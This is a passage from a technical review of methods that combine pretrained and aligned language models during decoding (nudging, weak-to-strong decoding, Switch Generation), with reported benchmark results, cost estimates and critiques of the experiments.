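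### What low certainty means

The threshold is meant to detect stylistic choices, such as how to open an answer. But the large model can also be uncertain because it has not learned a fact well, and then the small model, which has learned fewer facts, chooses the token.

Suppose the partial answer is "Jane Asher married", and the large pretrained model gives "Gerald" a probability of 0.35 and "Paul" 0.30. Greedy decoding would correctly write "Gerald". But if the threshold γ is 0.4, the program calls the small aligned model instead, which may well write "Paul". If the large model's probabilities are accurate, a name it gives a probability of 0.35 is right about 35% of the time, so calling the small model helps only if that model is right more often, which a model with a tenth of the parameters usually isn't.

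Like the entropy router, nudging doesn't correct a wrong name when the pretrained model is confident in it. It also hands some positions to the aligned model where the uncertainty is only between equally good wordings, though this does little harm to accuracy. Wang and colleagues use the same signal in the opposite way, giving uncertain positions to the pretrained model to make answers more varied.

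Based on sample answers, Fei and colleagues report that the inserted words are mostly formatting and transitions, such as "Great", "1." and "Here", while the large pretrained model supplies most of the facts and calculations. They do not count the words by type, and in some examples the small model seems to supply content too. One question was whether it is plausible that Max Scherzer, a baseball player, scored in extra time in the World Cup. In the nudged OLMo answer, the small model appears to have inserted "implausible", which is the answer itself. That answer happened to be correct, whereas the large model alone had called Scherzer a soccer player. In a Gemma answer about joining the FBI, the inserted words appear to include "psychological", which specifies the type of evaluation applicants must pass.

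The tests were not well suited to detecting factual errors introduced this way. Multiple-choice prompts already contain the possible answers, so the small model seldom has to recall a name. Fei and colleagues did not test nudging on TriviaQA or on biographies, where the small model would have to. They acknowledge that the rule assumes a well-calibrated pretrained model, and suggest that future rules could also consider the small model's probabilities. Another option is to add a critical-token classifier that leaves uncertain names and dates to the large model.

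*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues that nudging does not separate content from structure, so a general aligned model can override what a specialized pretrained model learned about its field. It makes the same objection to blending the two models' probabilities according to their confidence. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) reports several combinations of models and tasks in which the pretrained model performed worse with guidance from an aligned model than without it. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses a scoring model to adjust the pretrained model's probabilities at selected positions instead of replacing tokens, so a fact the pretrained model favours keeps some of its advantage.

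### The share of inserted words and the cost

Fei and colleagues report that the small aligned model inserted around 10% of the tokens on the standard tests. On open-ended instructions, the share was 5.5% for Gemma 2, 15.7% for Llama 2 and 17.9% for OLMo.

On 100 maths problems with Gemma 2 models, nudging was nearly 10 times as fast as averaging and 18 times as fast as proxy tuning. These figures are for models called through an API, where each call reprocesses the whole text. Averaging and proxy tuning need a call for every token, while nudging requests 16 tokens at a time from the large model and discards whatever follows the first uncertain one. On the open-ended instructions, nudging discarded between 48% and 76% of the tokens the large model generated.

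Developers who run both models themselves can stop the large model at the first uncertain token. Fei and colleagues expect this to be nearly as fast as running the pretrained model alone, and a rough count supports them. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model writes a 200-token answer into which a 7-billion-parameter model inserts 20 one-token words. The large model processes all 200 tokens, and the small one generates 320 and reads another 180. If compute is proportional to parameter count, the total is about 1.25 times that of the large model alone. The two models need memory for 77 billion parameters, about half of what the critical-token method needs with two 70-billion-parameter models and its classifier.

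### Weak-to-strong decoding: a single switch

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that many of the insertions come early when Llama 3 8B Instruct nudges a pretrained model of 70 billion parameters. A simpler design therefore has the small aligned model write the opening and the pretrained model write the rest. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this weak-to-strong decoding in *Well Begun is Half Done*.

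They first tested whether the opening is the hard part. For each of over 700 prompts, they took the first 100 tokens of a good answer and had a pretrained model write nine alternative openings. The pretrained model ranked the good opening only in the middle by probability, although that opening tended to lead to better complete answers. Once the model was given part of a good answer, the rest became much easier to predict, and most of the improvement came within the first few tokens.

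The small model drafts up to 512 tokens, and the large pretrained model reads the draft in one pass and computes the probability p of each token in it. Because single probabilities fluctuate, Song and colleagues smooth them over a window of six tokens. The switch comes at the first token i for which

(pᵢ₋₅ × pᵢ₋₄ × … × pᵢ)^(1/6) ≥ 0.8.

Nudging calls the small model when the large one has low confidence in its own next token. The small model continues the text until the draft reaches a token that the large model can predict. The program keeps the draft up to that token, and the large model writes everything after it.

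This rule can reduce factual accuracy. Suppose the small model drafts six tokens, and the large model gives a probability of 0.3 to one of them, a wrong name, and 0.95 to each of the others. The name's low probability pulls the smoothed value down to 0.78, which delays the switch to the large model. The small model keeps writing, and the wrong name stays in the answer.

For the drafts, Song and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on preference pairs for some 31,000 prompts. The results with the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent, were:

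| Test | Pretrained alone | With Lin and colleagues' prompt | Weak-to-strong decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless requests | 58.1 | 84.2 | 97.1 |
| TruthfulQA, true | 48.4 | 86.9 | 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 45.9 | 76.5 | 85.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 2.5 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | – | 82.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 51.8 | – | 53.1 |

The first row shows how often a reward model preferred the answer to a reference answer. Gemma 2 27B showed a similar pattern, with an AlpacaEval score of 23.3%. Instruction-following improved greatly, and maths and programming did not get worse. But the share of true answers on TruthfulQA was about the same as with the fixed prompt, so the second model mainly made answers more informative and better liked.

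Song and colleagues do not report the small draft model's own scores on TruthfulQA, so it is hard to tell how much of the truthfulness came from the pretrained model. The draft and the whole answer both had a limit of 512 tokens there, so the small model could have written everything. On AlpacaEval, making it harder to switch models raised the score, which suggests that the small model's writing accounted for much of the gain.

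The opening often contains more than a greeting, and the small model may already have stated important facts before the switch. The switch came inside the detailed answer in 57 of 100 sampled AlpacaEval answers, and during an initial analysis of the question in another 33. When asked which US state produces the most peaches, the system correctly named California in its second sentence, while the same pretrained model with the fixed prompt answered Georgia. The system later listed Bartlett, a pear, among California's leading peaches.

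On maths problems, the switch came earlier and the pretrained model determined the result. The draft model alone scored 77.3% on GSM8K, but writing the openings for the pretrained Gemma 2 2B raised Gemma's score only from 33.6% to 39.1%. The waiting time per token, measured on 20 prompts, was 0.84 to 1.03 times that of the pretrained model alone.

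## Switch Generation: taking turns by segment

Weak-to-strong decoding switches models once per answer, while Switch Generation can switch after every 50 tokens, or about 40 words. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*. It combines the pretrained, instruction-tuned and aligned versions of one model. Developers produce the first two in the process of making the third, then rarely use them. A fourth model, the router, selects which of the three generates each segment.

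### Training the router on outcomes

The router's input is the question, the partial answer with markers showing which model wrote each segment, and a request for the number of the model that should write next. The router starts as a copy of the aligned model and has 8 billion parameters, as many as each of the models it chooses between, though Feng and colleagues call it small.

Its training labels come from trying out each choice:

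1. For a given question, the program writes part of an answer, choosing a model at random for each segment. It stops somewhere between 10% and 90% of the maximum length.
2. Each of the three models adds one segment to this partial answer, which gives three versions.
3. The program finishes each version 32 times, again choosing models at random, and scores the 96 complete answers with the task's own measure.
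4. The model whose segment led to the highest average score becomes the label.

Suppose the question is whom Jane Asher married in 1981, and the partial answer has covered her acting career but not her husband. A complete answer scores 1 if it names Gerald Scarfe and 0 otherwise. With invented results, the label would come out like this:

| Model writing the next segment | Correct answers out of 32 | Average score |
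|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20 | 0.63 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11 | 0.34 |
| Aligned | 14 | 0.44 |

The router would learn to output the pretrained model's number after this partial answer. Nobody has to label which tokens state facts. Co-LLM's router learns from each model's probability for the next correct token, whereas this router learns from how the whole answer turns out.

Labels are unreliable when two models perform similarly. Suppose one model's segments would lead to correct answers 60% of the time in the long run and the other's 50%. With 32 attempts each, the worse model would still come out ahead about 17% of the time. The label records only which model did better, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win in the router's training.

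The labels also measure how well a segment works when random choices follow it, although the finished system doesn't choose randomly. A segment that states the answer is fairly safe from bad choices later, while one that prepares for a good answer may not lead to one. In the worst case that Xiong and colleagues constructed, only one of 59,049 sequences of choices ends well, and 32 random continuations would almost never include it.

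The procedure takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues produced 10,000 labels per task, and each label required 96 continuations, so their 18 tasks required about 17 million continuations.

### Writing an answer

During generation, the aligned model always writes the first and last segments. For each of the others, the router assigns a probability to every model. The program keeps the most probable models, as few as it needs to reach a total of at least 0.7, and draws one at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the router gives the three models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two remain and the second writes the segment a third of the time. An answer has at most 512 tokens, or 11 segments, so the router makes at most nine choices, while the critical-token classifier would make up to 512.

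Segments this long can't isolate a name, so the pretrained model writes names and dates together with the sentences around them. This gives it more room to drift from the question. It also writes more of the words leading up to a name, which reduces the risk that the aligned model steers it towards the wrong one. But if the aligned model answers a short factual question within its first 50 tokens, the pretrained model doesn't contribute to the answer.

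### Results with three versions of Tulu 3

The main experiments used three models: the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and the instruction-tuned and final versions of Tulu 3, an open series of models trained from it. The 18 tests covered tasks where a pretrained model might help, such as knowledge and creativity, tasks where it might hurt, such as reasoning and safety, and tasks where its effect was unclear. The table shows percentage scores for six of the tests, with a router trained separately for each task.

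| Test | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Aligned | Switch Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, short factual questions | 15.3 | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| WikiDYK, facts from Wikipedia | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| AbstainQA, knowing when to decline | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 27.2 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 38.1 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 58.3 |

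On PopQA, the system answered 65 more of 1,000 questions correctly than the aligned model did, too many to attribute to chance. On WikiDYK, it answered only 14 more of 765 correctly, and Feng and colleagues do not mark this gain as statistically significant.

Switch Generation had the best score on 13 of the 18 tests, with an average improvement of 12.9% over the other methods. That figure is relative, so small gains on very hard tests can raise it a lot. On WikiDYK, for example, nine more correct answers than the next-best method count as a 26% improvement. Of the five tests where Switch Generation did not have the best score, four were in the group where the pretrained model was expected to help: writing poems, reflecting several viewpoints, producing random numbers and varying film reviews.

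AbstainQA scores a model on whether it answers when it would be right and declines when it would be wrong. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well by declining often, which may be why the pretrained model beat the aligned one. The combined system made the right decision on 20 more of the 178 questions than the pretrained model. However, it scored 60.7%, slightly below the pretrained model alone, when it used a single router trained on all the tasks together. Feng and colleagues don't report correct answers and refusals separately, so the system could make better decisions about when to answer and still give users fewer correct answers.

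The aligned model alone scored 57.5 on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions and the only general test of instruction-following. Every combination of models, including Switch Generation, scored lower. The pretrained model alone scored 14.5.

CocoNot consists mainly of requests that a model should decline or question. Switch Generation scored highest on it, ahead of a model made by averaging the three models' parameters (66.0%), the instruction-tuned model (64.0%) and the aligned model (53.1%). A program scores the responses by looking for phrases that signal a refusal, so the result doesn't show whether the system also turned down harmless requests. Feng and colleagues warn that the earlier versions have mostly had no safety training and could override the aligned model's safeguards.

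### Only the pretrained and aligned models

The instruction-tuned model may account for some of these gains. Feng and colleagues also ran the system without it, using the router they had trained on all the tasks with three models:

| Test | Pretrained | Aligned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 15.3 | 31.2 | 34.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 10.4 | 29.0 | 32.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 38.1 | 35.2 | 45.6 |

This is the cleanest test of the pair, and the factual gains are modest, with 34 more correct answers out of 1,000 on PopQA and 22 more out of 617 on TruthfulQA. If the errors were independent, two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about one time in ten on PopQA and one time in six on TruthfulQA. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard is much too large to be due to chance.

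An intermediate version of Tulu 3, saved after preference training but before the final reinforcement learning, by itself does as well as the pair on TruthfulQA, scoring 32.6%. On PopQA it scores 31.1%, which is lower than the pair's score.

The pretrained model's low scores alone are poor evidence of what it has learned, because Feng and colleagues gave it no worked examples. On some multiple-choice tests it did worse than random guessing. When given a reading question with four options, it listed the letters and then invented another question. When asked for the sum of the odd integers from 11 to 39, it repeated a similar question with 49 as the upper limit and kept answering 275. Khalil and Mourad used few-shot completion and found that pretrained models could recall more than their aligned versions, but zero-shot prompts can't show whether the same is true of this Llama model.

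In the combined system, the aligned model's opening replaces worked examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that the earlier models become useful once they have such an opening to continue, which fits what Jin and colleagues saw with Mistral. The pretrained model could therefore contribute facts despite its 15.3%.

The published examples don't establish that it did. One question asks which place in the West Bank people have associated with the temptation of Christ since at least the 4th century. The pretrained model answered the Church of the Holy Sepulchre, the instruction-tuned model Jericho and the aligned model the Mount of Olives, while Switch Generation correctly answered the Mount of Temptation. But that name appears within the first 27 words, which the aligned model writes under the default settings, so the correct answer came from another random sample of the same model that had answered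 the Mount of Olives.

Feng and colleagues sampled text from all the models and report no scores for greedy decoding. The aligned model alone might achieve part of the gain on factual questions if it used greedy decoding.

They also never ran the system with only the other two models, which would show whether the pretrained model is worth keeping. The closest test used the same router to switch among three models, each specialized in a different field. The average gain over the best single model was 3.1%, compared with 14.3% for the pretrained and aligned pair. That favours the pair, but the specialists also started from higher scores on TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench Hard, which left less room for improvement.

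With three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, the router trained on Tulu raised the PopQA score from 25.6% for the best single model to 27.6%, and the TruthfulQA score from 63.3% to 66.6%. The pretrained Qwen model did slightly better on PopQA than the aligned one even without examples (24.1% vs. 23.3%). The router also helped on tasks it was not trained on. The Tulu system scored 31.5% on medical exam questions, compared with 28.1% for the aligned model, but it beat the averaged model by only 0.2 points on a set of knowledge puzzles.

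### Segment length and the trained router

Feng and colleagues varied the segment length and replaced the trained router with two simpler ones. One of these is the aligned model, given the same prompt but not trained as a router.

| Setting | TruthfulQA | Viewpoints | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained router, 50 tokens | 39.2 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 37.7 |
| 100 tokens | 30.3 | 53.3 | 44.7 | 40.4 | 32.0 |
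| 30 tokens | 35.8 | 55.7 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 33.8 |
| 20 tokens | 32.6 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 31.8 |
| 10 tokens | 31.0 | 54.5 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 32.8 |
| Random choice | 27.1 | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 27.9 |
| Untrained router | 31.1 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 32.1 |

Segments of 50 tokens worked best on every test except the one on viewpoints. The margin is surprisingly large. On PopQA, using 30 or 100 tokens instead loses more than half of the gain over the aligned model. If the other lengths reused a router trained on 50-token segments, the comparison would favour 50. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether segments are better than single tokens in general, and Feng and colleagues did not run Co-LLM, nudging or the critical-token method.

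The paper reports that the trained router beat both simpler ones on all five tests, but in its results random choice scored 54.8 on viewpoints, higher than the trained router's 53.2.

On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing models at random scored 15 points above the best single model, three quarters of the full method's gain. Since the choices were random, their quality can't explain this gain. Switching may lengthen the answers, so that the models work through more steps before giving a final answer. The printed answers from Switch Generation are mostly longer and more explicit than those of the single models, and Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless extra tokens can improve recall. Running the aligned model in all three roles would separate the benefit of a longer answer from that of a second model.

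On PopQA, the aligned model alone scored 31.2%, random switching scored 27.9%, and the trained router scored nearly ten points higher than random switching. The trained router also beat random switching by 12 points on TruthfulQA and 15 on GSM8K, but by only five on BIG-Bench Hard. Picking one model for the whole answer worked less well on factual questions. RouteLLM, an existing method that does this, scored 31.3% on PopQA and 34.4% on TruthfulQA.

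### Which model writes the facts

To see what each model contributed, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o label every segment with a skill, such as knowledge recall, reasoning or following instructions. A manual check of 100 labels found 86% agreement. The system used the pretrained model most often for recalling knowledge and the aligned model most often for reasoning.

This division of labour is desirable, but GPT-4o labelled each segment's function, not its factual accuracy. A segment's position in the answer may also explain some of the pattern. The aligned model wrote more of the beginnings and endings, partly because the default settings require it to, and the other two models wrote more of the middle, where an answer tends to give background.

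Feng and colleagues illustrate the changing skills with a response about a film in which the actor Glenn Strange played Frankenstein's monster. Before giving its final answer, *House of Frankenstein*, the response wrongly says that Strange played the monster in the original *Frankenstein*, a role played by Boris Karloff. A score based on the final answer ignores such errors.

Across TruthfulQA, AbstainQA and BIG-Bench Hard, Switch Generation solved 10.7% of the problems that no single model had solved. It failed on 8.2% that at least one of them had solved, for a net benefit of 2.5%. Feng and colleagues interpret the 10.7% as new skills from collaboration. However, each single model had only one sampled attempt, and another attempt at a multiple-choice question is sometimes right by luck. Repeating the single-model runs would show how many problems go from unsolved to solved, or the reverse,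 without any switching.

Feng and colleagues also looked for orders of models that work well, such as pretrained, then instruction-tuned, then aligned. For each order, they compared how often it occurs with its benefit, which is the average score of answers that contain it minus the average score of answers that don't. The two are positively related, and the researchers conclude that the router finds helpful orders and uses them more. But R² is 0.017, so frequency accounts for 1.7% of the variation in benefit. The router may also choose certain orders for easier questions, so the benefit may not be an effect of the order.

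### Routing compared with averaging the models

Feng and colleagues conclude that routing suits pretrained and aligned models best. They compared four kinds of method, testing two existing examples of each, and averaged the scores over the 18 tests. The routing methods averaged 31.2, those that merge the models' parameters 29.9, those that exchange text between models 26.3, and those that combine logits 19.0.

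The group averages hide large differences within each group. The individual scores give these averages, with the aligned model added for comparison:

| Method | Average over 18 tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy soup (averaged parameters) | 35.9 |
| RouteLLM (trained router, one choice per answer) | 33.3 |
| Aligned model alone | 32.7 |
| Prompted router, one choice per answer | 29.0 |
| DARE-TIES (selective merging of parameters) | 23.9 |

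Greedy soup starts with the model that does best on a development set and averages in another model's parameters only if the result improves. It had the highest average score of the existing methods, and the parameter group finished second only because DARE-TIES did so badly. The routing group's average was lower than that of the aligned model alone. Greedy soup produces a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running the aligned model. But on PopQA, which tests recall, it gained only 0.1 points over the aligned model, while Switch Generation gained 6.5.

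The logit methods had a poor chance from the start. One gave all three models a weight of a third at every token. The other, which Feng and colleagues call proxy tuning, adds the difference between the best and worst model to the best one:

s(v) = s_best(v) + (s_best(v) − s_worst(v)).

The version of proxy tuning tested here subtracts the worst model on a test, so when that is the pretrained model, it subtracts the supposed source of facts. It scored 2.8% on TruthfulQA. The experiments did not test the usual form of proxy tuning, which adds the effect of tuning a small model to a larger pretrained model.

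The ranking also changes with the models. Feng and colleagues later used their MoCo library to compare 26 methods on one set of three specialized models and another of three general-purpose assistants. Methods that work on the parameters did best there, averaging 60.1 against 53.5 for all methods, but most of them require models with the same architecture. The comparison left out pretrained models, which Switch Generation was designed for, according to the library's documentation.

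### Cost and distillation

Four models with 8 billion parameters each need 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 for the aligned model alone. The public code, *switch_generation* by BunsenFeng, assigns each model its own graphics processor. Generation time should grow much less than memory use because only one model generates text at a time and the router runs once per segment, provided each model stores its earlier computations and processes only the new text.

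Feng and colleagues also distilled the full system into a single model by training the aligned model on answers the system generated. The trained model recovered 57.5% of the gain and, by their count, needed a quarter of the computation to run. They suggest that the aligned model regains abilities it had at earlier stages of training.

Training on good answers might help regardless of which model wrote them. Yang and colleagues improved factual recall by rewarding a model's own correct answers, without using a pretrained model. A fair control would train the aligned model on an equal number of its own best answers to the same questions. If that helped as much, developers could skip the router, its millions of continuations and the second model.
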